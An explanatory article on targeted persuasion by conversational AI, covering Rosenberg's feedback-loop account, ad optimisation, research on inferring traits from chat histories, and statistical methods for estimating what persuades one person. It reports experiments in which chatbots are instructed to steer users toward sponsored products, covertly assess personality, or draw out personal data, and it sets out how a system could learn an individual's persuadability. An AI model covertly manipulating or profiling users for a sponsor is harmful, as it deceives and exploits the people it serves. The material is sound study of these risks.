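# Targeted persuasion by conversational AI: how a system could learn what influences one person, and the case for regulating it

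## How does persuasion by a chatbot differ from an advertisement?

Targeted persuasion by conversational AI is the attempt to change what one particular person believes, wants or does, using a chatbot or voice assistant that adapts what it says to that person. The term covers both talking a smoker into quitting and talking a pensioner into a bad investment. The engineer and entrepreneur Louis Rosenberg calls the practice targeted conversational influence, and has argued since 2023 that it amounts to a new medium. It has obvious commercial uses. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites an estimate that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products, and large companies have begun experimenting with sponsored content inside chatbots. Whether a system can persuade in this way, how large the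 effect is, and whether anyone uses it are separate questions, and evidence on one does not answer the others.

In a hypothetical case, a woman tells an assistant on her phone that she has slept badly for weeks. The company that operates the assistant has a contract with a maker of sleep supplements, the sponsor, and earns money on each bottle that users buy. She does not know about the contract. The assistant could only answer her, or it could answer and add a clearly marked advertisement. It could also ask what she has already tried, learn that sleeping pills frighten her because her mother became dependent on them, and two messages later mention the supplement as something herbal that nobody gets hooked on.

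The assistant runs on a language model, a program that continues a piece of text plausibly, one word or part of a word at a time. Its builders first train it on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns the patterns of language and a good deal about the world. They then fit it to a job in a second phase, called post-training, by having it imitate sample answers or by scoring its answers and adjusting the program so that high-scoring ones become more likely. The score can reflect accuracy or politeness, but also sales or clicks, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) demonstrated at Meta in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*.

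Before the woman types anything, the operator has given the model a set of instructions, called the system prompt, which she normally does not see. It may set a tone, rule out certain subjects, or direct the model to steer people with sleep trouble towards the supplement. The operator can add or remove that last instruction without retraining the model. A memory feature carries information from earlier conversations into later ones, so a remark she makes about her mother in March is still available in June. A profile is the information a system uses to predict how she will respond. Some of it is stored, like her age or the remark in March, and some is momentary, like the fact that she is writing at three in the morning.

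### How a targeted ad works

Suppose the supplement maker buys ordinary advertising on a social network instead. Someone at the company picks an audience, such as adults aged 35 to 60 who are interested in sleep products, and settles the text and picture well before anyone sees them. The network then runs an automatic auction for space on people's screens. The highest bid does not always win. Meta, for example, also estimates how likely a given person is to act on the ad, according to Jon Loomer's Pubcast (2025), a podcast on Meta advertising.

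If the ad wins a place in the woman's feed, the network adds one impression to the ad's total, and one click if she clicks. Advertisers look at the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by impressions, and the cost per result, which is the money spent divided by the number of purchases, installs or other actions they want. Meta's *Understanding and optimizing your ad campaign*, a guide for advertisers, recommends comparing age groups and testing pictures against each other. The advertiser then shifts its budget towards whatever did best.

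This kind of learning takes time and responses from many people. Meta puts the minimum for a stable result at 50 events over seven days, and warns that a significant edit can restart the learning period. Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it* gives a similar figure for automated bidding, up to around 50 conversions (purchases or other successes) or three full cycles from click to conversion. In the Facebook data of Jiang and colleagues, the click-through rate was about 3 percent. At that rate, 50 clicks take about 1,600 showings, and purchases are rarer than clicks, so the woman's own reaction has very little effect on what the system learns.

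Platforms have automated much of this work. Meta offers developers an interface that lets software create, pause and revise ads based on real-time performance data. PPC Land's *Meta ad spend returns $4.13 per dollar* (2026) describes another tool, in testing in June 2026, that analyses which ads perform well and why, then helps generate the next batch. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) reported that advertisers would need to supply only context and guidance.

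Ad wording can be optimised in the same way. Jiang and colleagues collected past Facebook campaigns in which advertisers had run several texts with the same picture and targeting. They paired the texts, trained a scoring model on which of each pair had the higher click-through rate, and then trained a language model, AdLlama, to write text that the scoring model rates highly. In a ten-week randomised trial in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers, those who had AdLlama achieved a click-through rate 6.7 percent higher than those who had a model trained only to imitate good ads. The rise is small in absolute terms, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent, but it was measured in real advertising rather than in a laboratory. AdLlama learned in a single round, from old campaigns and the pooled clicks of thousands of people per text. It does not adjust to the woman in the example, and a human advertiser has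 to select each text before anybody sees it.

### Rosenberg's feedback loop

Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, a short workshop paper, described a different procedure. He had come to the subject early and from the seller's side, having applied for a patent on "conversational advertising" in 2005. His system goes through four steps:

1. It attempts some influence on an individual.
2. It senses how that person reacts.
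3. It adjusts its tactics to increase the effect.
4. It repeats the first three steps.

Rosenberg himself remarks that people usually call this a conversation. In the sleep case, the assistant mentions that many people find a supplement helpful, and the woman writes that she would rather not take anything. The assistant then drops the product and asks what worries her, and she explains about her mother. In its next message, the assistant bases its pitch on her objection, presenting the supplement as the opposite of a sleeping pill.

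Rosenberg takes his formal description from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system towards a goal by feedback. For example, a homeowner sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 17. The gap between the goal *r* and the measurement *y* is *r* − *y* = 3 degrees, so the thermostat turns on the heating until the gap closes. In the sleep case, the woman takes the place of the house and the sponsor's goal is a purchase. The language model, working under its system prompt, is the controller, and its messages correspond to the heat. The sensor is whatever picks up her reactions, which in a typed chat means her words. Rosenberg expected voice and webcams to add vocal tone, facial expression and even pupil size.

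When a chatbot adjusts its persuasion to a person's responses, that person does not set the goal. In *AIs Are Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind*, a statement published by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, Rosenberg distinguishes a tool, which amplifies what its user puts in, from a body-worn device that also feeds back output to influence its user. He wants regulators to ban this closed loop.

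The thermostat comparison overstates how well such a system would work. A thermometer measures temperature directly, but a chat provides no direct measure of belief, and "that sounds interesting" may be mere politeness. Heating reliably warms a house, whereas an argument that persuades one person can irritate another, so the system first has to learn what effects its messages have. It cannot rerun the conversation to see how the woman would have responded to a different message. She can also close the app or ask a pharmacist.

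Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, applies the same feedback loop to glasses that place computer-generated people in the wearer's surroundings. In his example, a man who is thinking of buying a car overhears a simulated couple at the next café table praising theirs. When the system detects that his attention rises at a mention of the engine, it steers their conversation to performance. Both this paper and the 2023 one are forecasts. They report no experiments and mostly describe what such systems could do or are likely to do. Later sections cover the evidence gathered since then.

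### Generated ads and conversations

Generative AI can also tailor ads more closely to a viewer without any dialogue. In a 2023 article for VentureBeat, a technology news site, Rosenberg used the term "targeted generative advertising" for images, video and other content that look like ordinary ads but that an AI system creates on the spot for one viewer, using the sponsor's goal and the viewer's personal data. The system could even tailor the fonts, the punctuation, and the age and clothing of the people in the picture. Targeted conversational influence pursues the sponsor's goal through dialogue instead. A generative ad might show the woman with the sleep trouble a picture of somebody her own age lying awake in a bedroom like hers, while the exchange about her mother is an example of conversational influence.

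Chatbot persuasion and advertising overlap somewhat, since Rosenberg expects generated ads to improve with feedback too, as platforms learn which faces hold a viewer's attention. But a viewer cannot reply to an ad and get an answer.

AI-personalised ads exist in a crude form. 404 Media's *The Future of Advertising Is AI Generated Ads That Are Directly Personalized* describes a Ticketmaster campaign with invented families whose team colours change, presumably according to what the platform knows about the viewer. The campaign changes the team within a template, which is some way short of composing an ad for one person. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that advertisers would increasingly supply just a business objective and a means of payment, and leave the rest to AI, including making material for different people.

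| | Conventional targeted ad | Automatically optimised ad | Conversation with a sponsor's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | The advertiser, in a separate slot | The advertiser, with software choosing or drafting the versions | The assistant that the person asked for help |
| What adapts | Audience, budget and later versions of the ad | The choice of ad for each viewer; wording and pictures across many versions | Every reply, including what it contains about rival products |
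| How fast | Days or weeks | Milliseconds to choose an ad, often days to learn how a new one performs | From one message to the next |
| What the person discloses | Clicks, purchases, profile data | The same, over long histories | Reasons, worries and objections in his or her own words |
| Can outsiders see the message? | Usually | Often, where the platform keeps a public ad library | Only with access to the chat or the operator's logs |
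| Is it recognisable as promotion? | Usually, from its position or label | Usually, from its position or label | Only if the operator marks it or the pitch is obvious |

Outsiders can examine an advertising campaign more easily than persuasion by a chatbot. The 404 Media reporter saw one Ticketmaster ad, searched Facebook's ad library and found the others. Nobody could search for the sponsor's message in the sleep conversation that way, because it exists only as replies to one woman. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing such a system is hard without access to its objectives, constraints and logs.

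*Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (Lachman, 2026) contrasts chatbots with billboards and used-car salesmen, which are obviously there to make money and which people can walk away from. A chatbot's pitch may go unnoticed and sound as if it comes from a trusted friend. The contrast is only partly fair, because many users also struggle to identify ordinary ads, as Salvi and colleagues acknowledge.

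### What is new and what is only cheaper

Rosenberg's comparison of 2023 social media campaigns to buckshot fired at broad groups does not fit the ad platforms of 2026. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a two-stage system. One model processes thousands of a person's past views, clicks and purchases in order, ahead of time, and stores a compressed summary. A second model combines that summary with fresh signals from the person and with the available ads, and produces the final ranking under strict time limits. Meta reports that this system, together with other improvements, raised conversions by 6 percent on Instagram and 3 percent on Facebook. The system has a goal, a sensor and a controller, and it predicts the behaviour of individuals.

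Ad platforms and chatbots both use feedback loops and can both learn about individuals, but they differ in the information they exchange with the person. An ad platform can infer from the woman's browsing that she is interested in sleep products, but it cannot ask why she has never bought one. It can show her another finished ad and record whether she clicks. The assistant's operator gets her reason in a sentence, and the model can write an answer to that reason while she is still thinking about it.

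Human salespeople have always adapted their pitch to each customer. Rosenberg uses this comparison to explain the danger of conversational AI, pointing out in an article for CEPA, a policy institute, that a good seller does not hand over a document with a fixed set of arguments. He responded in 2023 to the objection that there is therefore nothing new to fear, saying that AI systems would perceive more than people do, including fleeting facial expressions and changes in blood flow under the skin, and would be trained in sales tactics and psychology. Perceiving those signals requires a camera, and in a typed chat the assistant has less to go on than a salesperson who meets the customer in person. Rosenberg also cites DeepNash, an AI system that learned to bluff human players at the board game Stratego, but success in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner is weak evidence that an AI system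 can talk someone into a purchase.

His broader argument concerns an imbalance between the two parties, which by 2026 he had divided into seven asymmetries:

- **Familiarity:** the agent has personal data about the user, who knows nothing about the agent.
- **Emotional:** it can assess her feelings, while any feeling it displays is fabricated.
- **Continuity:** the platform keeps track of which tactics worked on her, while she may believe that she is meeting a different character each time.
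- **Information:** it can cite more than she could check during the conversation.
- **Strategic:** it may have training in negotiation, game theory and cognitive biases.
- **Intelligence:** it matches or exceeds human performance on a growing range of tasks.
- **Authority:** people who regard it as cleverer than themselves may stop using their own judgement.

Rosenberg writes that several of these have no equivalent in human dealings, which is an overstatement for some of them. A car dealer with a good customer file knows far more about the buyer than the buyer knows about the dealer, practised sellers feign warmth, and patients defer to doctors. Continuity has the strongest case for being new. A shop can keep notes on its customers, but it can't have the same seller serve them in every shop in town while appearing to be a different person in each.

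Much of the remaining difference is cost. Half an hour with a trained salesperson can pay for itself on a car but hardly ever on a bottle of supplements, so supplement makers buy ads. A language model makes long, adaptive sales conversations affordable for cheap goods and for very large numbers of people. Advertisers already fit messages to profiles and test many versions of them, and a language model lowers the cost of both. This could still matter a great deal, but it changes the amount of such persuasion rather than its kind.

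Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot's pitch can sit inside an answer the woman asked for and respond to what she writes back. Advisers on commission have long been able to do this too, but no network of advisers could offer a sponsor both central control and a complete record. A chatbot's operator can edit one system prompt to change what every user with sleep trouble reads that evening. Each conversation also leaves a transcript, which the operator can match with whether the user bought the product. A system could use these records to build what Rosenberg calls "persuasion profiles" for individual users.

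Salvi and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of the chat format from the effect of the sales goal. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and for each reader they marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among participants who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, 22.4 percent picked a sponsored book, about what chance would give. Among those who used a chatbot that put sponsored books first but described all books neutrally, 26.8 percent did, which was not significantly different from search. When the researchers instructed the same chatbots to persuade people towards the sponsored books, 61.2 percent picked one.

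The chat window alone had very little effect, but adding an instruction from the operator had a large one. The experiment does not show how much of the increase came from dialogue itself, because no group read an equally pushy advertisement in fixed text. It also does not support the idea that people recognize older forms of promotion more easily. Participants who noticed any steering were asked to name the promoted books, and those who noticed none scored zero. Average accuracy was 17.9 percent with the persuading chatbot and 2.9 percent on the search page. However, the sponsored items on the search page had no label, unlike those on most real shopping sites.

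In the transcripts, the tactic most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book was adding caveats to the other books, followed by describing those books flatly. Personalisation came third. These are only associations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. But they are consistent with a difference between ads and assistants that the thermostat comparison leaves out. The maker of a sleep supplement controls only its own ad, while an assistant that tells the woman what might help her sleep also describes the alternatives, including free ones.

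## What can a conversation reveal about a person?

The assistant in the sleep example learned about the woman's mother because the woman mentioned her. People reveal much of what a chatbot can learn about them this way, in passing, while asking for help with something else. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model flagged 34.5 percent of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. Half of the users had disclosed something within the first 14 percent of their messages, and on average the second half of a history contained nearly as many disclosures as the first.

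Few of these disclosures were facts that people would enter on a form. Age accounted for 1.5 percent of the flagged messages and gender for 0.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for work or education, 19 percent for habits and 12 percent for mood or personality. A seller of sleep supplements would probably find "I lie awake worrying about my job" more useful than a date of birth.

### Inference from wording and topic

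Deleting such statements does not make a chat history anonymous, because a model can guess a good deal from what remains. According to the summary in *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), Robin Staab and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could infer sensitive attributes from harmless-looking text nearly as well as people could, and far more cheaply. Staab's team used public Reddit posts, and researchers have since studied conversations with chatbots.

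Zaman and Garimella removed the messages in which users explicitly identified themselves. They then had Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download, use the remaining messages to guess the age bracket, gender and country of 1,057 users. They scored the guesses using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. To score high, a model must usually be right when it assigns someone to a group and must miss few of the group's members.

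| Attribute | Always guessing the commonest group | Conventional statistical classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The score for country was partly due to Brazilians writing in Portuguese, and the language model was barely better than the older method at guessing age. Its mistakes also followed a pattern. The researchers read the reasons it gave and found that it took technical topics as a sign that a user was male and Western, fluent English as a sign that they were American, and up-to-date interests as a sign that they were young. It correctly identified 89 percent of the men, but only half of the women and about half of the Pakistanis. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. A sponsor relying on these guesses might well mistake a female programmer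 in Lahore for a young American man and tailor its pitch to him.

The amount of text matters a lot. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, gave Kimi K2.6, a newer and stronger model, one conversation at a time and asked it for seven attributes of the user. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. On education it scored 33 out of 100, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 60. The researchers had switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save computing costs, so this may not be the best it can do. In the ChatGPT histories, correct guesses of gender or country usually needed only the first 5 percent of the messages, but donors had sent roughly a thousand messages each on average, so that is still about fifty.

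Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that a chatbot can treat two people differently without working out who they are. They placed questions about salaries, benefits and medical or legal matters after real conversations and compared the answers. The salary a model recommended could differ by up to $20,000 depending on the earlier conversation. Statistically significant gaps between demographic groups averaged only about $360. The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor of the advice.

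It is unclear whether conversations reveal more about a person's demographics than the data advertisers have used for two decades. Zaman and Garimella compared the ChatGPT histories of 212 Indian users with the same people's Google and YouTube records. The chats gave the best guesses of age, education and voting preference, while searches did better on gender, religion and income. Voting preference was hard to guess from any source, with a best score of 0.52.

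Personality is even harder to infer. Psychologists commonly describe it with the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had three models rate American adults from the transcripts of 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, then compared the ratings with the participants' own questionnaire answers. The highest correlation on any item was 0.27, which accounts for about 7 percent of the differences between people. In a related study, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) found that all correlations were below 0.26. One model in the 555-interview study gave almost the same ratings each time the researchers ran it, so a system's ratings can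 be very consistent but still wrong.

Models trained for the purpose seem to do better. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a small language model to sort people into three levels of each trait. It did better than chance in several cases but not all. The strongest result they highlight is for extraversion, where accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44 percent above the baseline. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, a report for Euronews, gives the highest accuracy as 61 percent. The model did poorly on conscientiousness and improved with longer histories.

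There is less evidence that a conversation can reveal someone's values, such as how much they care about tradition or independence. Yun and colleagues had 20 people in their twenties text a chatbot for about a month, then had a model fill in a 57-item values questionnaire on each person's behalf. Its answers matched theirs moderately well, though it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. After the study, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yet when shown two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the participants preferred the one based on their own answers to the one based on the model's. People may therefore overestimate how well a chatbot understands them, which could make them more receptive to its advice.

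### Asking

A chatbot can draw out information about a user's personality. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with GPT-4, varying only the model's instructions. When GPT-4 was instructed to act as an ordinary helpful assistant, its later estimates of the Big Five personality traits had an average correlation of 0.12 with the participants' own answers. Telling it to get to know the user raised the correlation to 0.22, and telling it to assess the user's personality without revealing that it was doing so raised it to 0.44. Participants found the covert assessment about as pleasant and natural as the getting-to-know-you chat, and rated both above the plain assistant. GPT-4 is an old model, but a better one would still depend on what the user has told it.

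People also disclose facts about themselves when a chatbot asks. For *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots that either had no special instructions or were told to collect personal data in one of three styles. More than 90 percent of the people assigned to a data-collecting chatbot disclosed some personal data, compared with 24 percent of those given a voluntary form that promised a more personalised experience. The chatbots that asked directly, or that stressed the benefits to the user, collected the most, but they also made people suspicious, and participants more often admitted to giving them false or incomplete answers. The third style, which was sociable and give-and-take, collected less but still far more than the chatbot without special instructions, and users saw it as the least risky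 of the three. Two of the three language models in the experiment were small enough to run without a data centre.

### What memory adds

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored about 80 users, who obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4 percent of the entries followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember" or "note that", so the system had apparently created the other 96 percent without being asked. A keyword search will miss some requests, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

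Just over half of the entries described something psychological, and of those, 73 percent recorded a desire: a preference, a wish or a goal. Passing emotions were much rarer. One entry noted a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. About a third of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI's documentation described the system as trained not to store sensitive details unless the user asks. (A later section deals with the law on such data.)

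A model acting as judge rated 77 percent of the entries as stated in or paraphrased from the user's own words, and 9 percent as weakly supported or unsupported. In one of the weaker cases, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and the system noted that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a wrong note about someone's fears or finances could carry over into every later conversation until the user found and deleted it.

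A chatbot that remembers more about a user does not necessarily have more influence over them. In *Tailored to you*, a preregistered trial at Google DeepMind (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile of the user drawn from a long intake survey, and a control group's started afresh every day. People clearly noticed the personalisation. But over the five days, all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and find it more competent, and they did so equally. Personalisation also did not make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance.

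The differences that did appear concerned advice and disclosure:

- **Following advice:** after the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The gap later narrowed, mainly in the survey group.
- **Asking other people:** by the end, the control and memory groups had become less comfortable seeking advice from humans. The survey group showed no such fall for friends and experts.
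- **Sharing information:** the number of personal disclosures rose in every group but faster in the memory group, although its members did not describe their conversations as more intimate.

The memory group's initial reluctance cannot have come from stored data, because on the first day its chatbot had none, only an instruction to personalise. The finding on disclosure would matter most for persuasion, since it suggests that memory may encourage people to disclose more, which would give the system more to store. But it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the difference in average disclosures (3.3 against 3.0) narrowly missed statistical significance. Akbulut and colleagues also told their models to use only what people had stated and not to speculate beyond it, and the chatbots had no sponsor and were not selling anything.

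### What voice, face and body sensors add

The vocal and facial signals that Rosenberg had in mind can be misread. Yun and colleagues give the example of a voice assistant that interprets a user's long pause before answering a question about religion as a sign that the question was sensitive. The example is an illustration, not a measurement, and the user could just as well have paused to do something else.

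Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, ran a direct test with signals from the body. Twenty-four participants wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil diameter. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen from a list. In two of the conversations, the model received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil diameter had varied during the last turn, along with resting averages. The first two conversations, one with sensing and one without, took place before participants knew that the chatbot could read these signals. The researchers then told them and repeated both conditions.

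Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Across all four conversations, participants moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53 percent) and 12 of 46 without (26 percent). On average, they moved 0.57 points further on the seven-point scale with sensing than without.

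These differences are large, but it is doubtful that the heart rate and pupil data caused them. Turning sensing on also gave the model instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. With sensing on, 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 percent with sensing off. A chatbot may simply be more persuasive when it makes statements than when it keeps asking questions.

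In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both data and instructions, but in only 15 percent when it had the instructions alone. The data changed what the model wrote, but this does not mean the model identified anyone's emotions correctly, since a racing heart can come from anger, interest or a tight headset. A fairer comparison would keep the instructions and give the model another person's heartbeat data.

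The sample was also tiny and came from a university, and each person discussed different topics in the different conditions. After the disclosure, ratings of persuasiveness fell and the advantage of sensing shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.33 points. The disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could explain the drop, rather than knowledge of the sensors. Participants' opinions showed no matching change. One participant who knew about the sensing still couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

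### Why a correct profile is not enough

Knowing that a person has a trait helps a system choose a message only if people with that trait respond best to a different message from people without it. Suppose a system correctly infers that the woman who sleeps badly is anxious. Suppose also that, among anxious and calm people alike, a reassuring message raises supplement purchases by 4 percentage points and a discount raises them by 6. The system should then offer her the discount whether or not she is anxious, so the inference gains the sponsor nothing.

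A profile can also predict what someone will do without predicting their persuadability, which is the difference a message makes to what they do. People who sleep badly probably buy more supplements than others do, with or without a pitch, so the likeliest buyers may be people whom the pitch does not affect at all.

The woman's comments about her mother look more useful than any trait, but they don't show whether the word "herbal" will calm her or seem to her like a sales trick. To estimate that, a system needs evidence of how people like her responded to different messages, and none of the inference studies above collected any. Where researchers have tested the link between knowing about people and persuading them, it can be weak. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in which tailoring arguments to people's demographics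 or existing opinions had only a small effect compared with changing the model's training or rhetorical strategy.

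## How could a system estimate what persuades one particular person?

To choose what to say to the woman in the sleep example, the assistant needs an estimate of her persuadability. Statisticians call a quantity of this kind a conditional treatment effect, and write it like this:

*τ*(*a*, *x*) = E[*Y*(*a*) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*]

*Y*(*a*) is the outcome if the person receives message *a*, and *Y*(0) is the outcome if she does not. For a purchase, each is 1 if she buys and 0 if she doesn't. For an opinion, each could be her agreement with a claim on a scale from 0 to 100. *x* is what the system knows about her, and E is the expected value, here the average over everyone with the same *x*. If 15 percent of people like her buy after the "herbal" pitch and 10 percent buy without it, the effect *τ* is 5 percentage points.

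Strictly speaking, the formula describes people like her. Adding details to *x* makes the group resemble her more closely but also makes it smaller, and a group that matches her in every respect has one member. For that one member, nobody can observe the difference, because the assistant cannot have the same conversation both with and without the pitch. Verhelst, Petit and colleagues (2023), in *Uplift vs. predictive modeling*, give the usual name for this obstacle, the fundamental problem of causal inference, and sort people by their two possible outcomes. Their example is an offer meant to stop customers from leaving a company. For the supplement, the four types look like this:

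| | Would buy without the pitch | Would not buy without the pitch |
|---|---|---|
| **Would buy after the pitch** | Sure thing | Persuadable |
| **Would not buy after the pitch** | Do-not-disturb | Lost cause |

If the woman buys after the pitch, her purchase doesn't show whether the pitch persuaded her or she would have bought anyway. The average effect doesn't show how many people the pitch persuaded, either. A pitch that raises sales by 10 percentage points may have won over 10 people in every 100 and put off nobody, or won over 30 and put off 20.

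### Likely buyers and persuadable buyers

A sponsor that targets the people most likely to buy can miss most of the sales a pitch could add. Suppose regular supplement users buy the product 60 percent of the time without a pitch and 62 percent with one, while people who have never taken supplements buy it 5 percent of the time without a pitch and 15 percent with one. An assistant that used a model to predict purchases would pitch to the regular users. Pitching to 1,000 of them would add 20 sales, while pitching to 1,000 newcomers would add 100.

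Targeting the least likely buyers may not work best either. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) analyses a field experiment that used messages to encourage more than 53,000 college students to renew their financial-aid applications early. In one year, nudging everyone raised early filing by an average of 6.4 percentage points, from a baseline of 37 percent. Targeting students with the lowest predicted chance of filing was detrimental, and targeting those in the middle worked best. The researchers estimate that nudging half of the students under their preferred rule would achieve about 75 percent of the benefit of nudging everyone, compared with an expected 50 percent for a randomly chosen half.

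Estimating persuadability directly is harder than predicting purchases because it requires estimating two rates and subtracting one from the other, so the errors in both affect the result. Verhelst and colleagues show that when these estimates are noisy enough, predicting purchases usually picks better targets, even though it doesn't measure persuadability.

The problem is easier once the assistant has decided to pitch to this woman and only has to choose the message. *Y*(0) is the same for every message, so the message with the highest success rate also has the largest effect. This holds only if the system has compared its messages fairly. If it mostly offers discounts to people who already seem keen, discounts will look more effective than they are. The chatbots' tactics in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues are hard to compare for the same reason. The standard remedy is to choose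 some messages at random.

### How many tries it takes

Suppose the assistant has two approaches. Reassurance leads to a purchase 10 percent of the time and a discount 20 percent of the time, but the system doesn't know this yet. Researchers usually plan a test so that it has a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of tries needed for each approach is then roughly

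*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements. The second bracket measures how much the outcomes vary by chance, and the last bracket is the gap the test has to detect. A smaller gap takes many more tries to detect. For example, telling 12 percent from 10 percent takes about 3,800 tries per approach.

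Even with the larger gap, the system would need about 400 sales attempts on one woman. At one a day, that would take more than a year, and she would probably have bought some of the sleep supplement, found out whether it works, or deleted the app long before the end. The attempts would also influence one another, since the fortieth discount would not affect her in the same way as the first.

A commercial system doesn't need to meet a scientist's standard of proof, because it can profit from guesses that are right slightly more often than wrong. But it still can't learn much from a few of one person's responses, so it has to use data from other users.

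Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, describe a simple way to estimate what persuades one person. They imagine a building with a revolving door, which keeps the heat in, next to a sliding door. A camera recognises each visitor, and a screen shows a message encouraging that person to use the revolving door. If a message works on 70 percent of all visitors but has worked only 30 percent of the time on one of them, the best estimate of its success rate for that visitor is between those two figures.

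The calculation starts with a prior, which describes how success rates vary across people before the system has learned anything about this one. A common choice is the beta distribution, written Beta(*α*, *β*), whose average is *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*). If earlier users' responses to reassurance fit Beta(2, 18), the average success rate is 2 ÷ 20, or 10 percent, and most people's rates lie between about 1 and 26 percent. This prior has the same weight in the estimate as 20 earlier tries with 2 successes.

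The assistant now tries reassurance on the woman five times and succeeds three times. The system updates the estimate by adding the 3 successes to the first number and the 2 failures to the second, which gives Beta(5, 20). The average is now 5 ÷ 25, or 20 percent.

Her own success rate is 60 percent, but the estimate rises only from 10 to 20 percent, because five tries are little evidence compared with the data from everyone else. If she kept responding at the same rate, the estimate would gradually move toward 60 percent. It would be 35 percent after 12 successes in 20 tries, and 52 percent after 60 in 100. The estimate of 20 percent is also very uncertain, with a plausible range of about 7 to 37 percent.

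Borrowing works well if the woman resembles the people in the prior. A system can use profile information to improve the match, by keeping separate priors for different groups, such as people who have mentioned a fear of sleeping pills. But if the system puts her in the wrong group, it starts from the wrong estimate and may need many tries to correct it.

### Trying and exploiting

The assistant also has to decide what to say next. If it always uses the message with the highest estimate, it may settle early on a mediocre one that happened to succeed twice. But it loses sales if it keeps experimenting with messages that its data suggest are worse. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler facing a row of them has to pay for every pull while finding out which machine pays best. In a contextual bandit problem, the system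 also uses what it knows about the situation, which here means the person and the conversation so far.

Kaptein and van Halteren used randomised probability matching. For each message, the system draws a random number from the beta distribution that describes its current estimate of how well the message works, then sends the message with the highest draw. Suppose that for this woman the distribution is Beta(5, 20) for reassurance and Beta(2, 18) for the discount, which the assistant has not yet tried on her. Reassurance will usually get the higher draw, but the discount will get it about 15 percent of the time. If the discount then works well, its distribution shifts upwards and the system picks it more often. If it works badly, the system gradually stops using it.

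This costs little computing power and needs no language model. It does require a fixed menu of messages, though. An advertiser can easily supply one, whereas a chatbot hardly ever writes the same message twice. A system would have to group replies into types such as "reassures" or "offers a discount", and two reassuring replies can differ a great deal in how well they work. (The next section covers reinforcement learning, which trains the chatbot's wording and its sequence of moves.)

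### Persuasion profiles before chatbots

The persuasion profiles that Rosenberg warned about go back more than a decade. Kaptein and van Halteren took the term from earlier work by Kaptein and Eckles and used it for a set of estimates of how well different influence strategies work on one user. The strategies came from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's list of six: reciprocity, scarcity, authority, commitment, consensus and liking. They concern how someone makes a request rather than what the request is for, so a profile built while encouraging someone to exercise could in principle help to sell that person a product.

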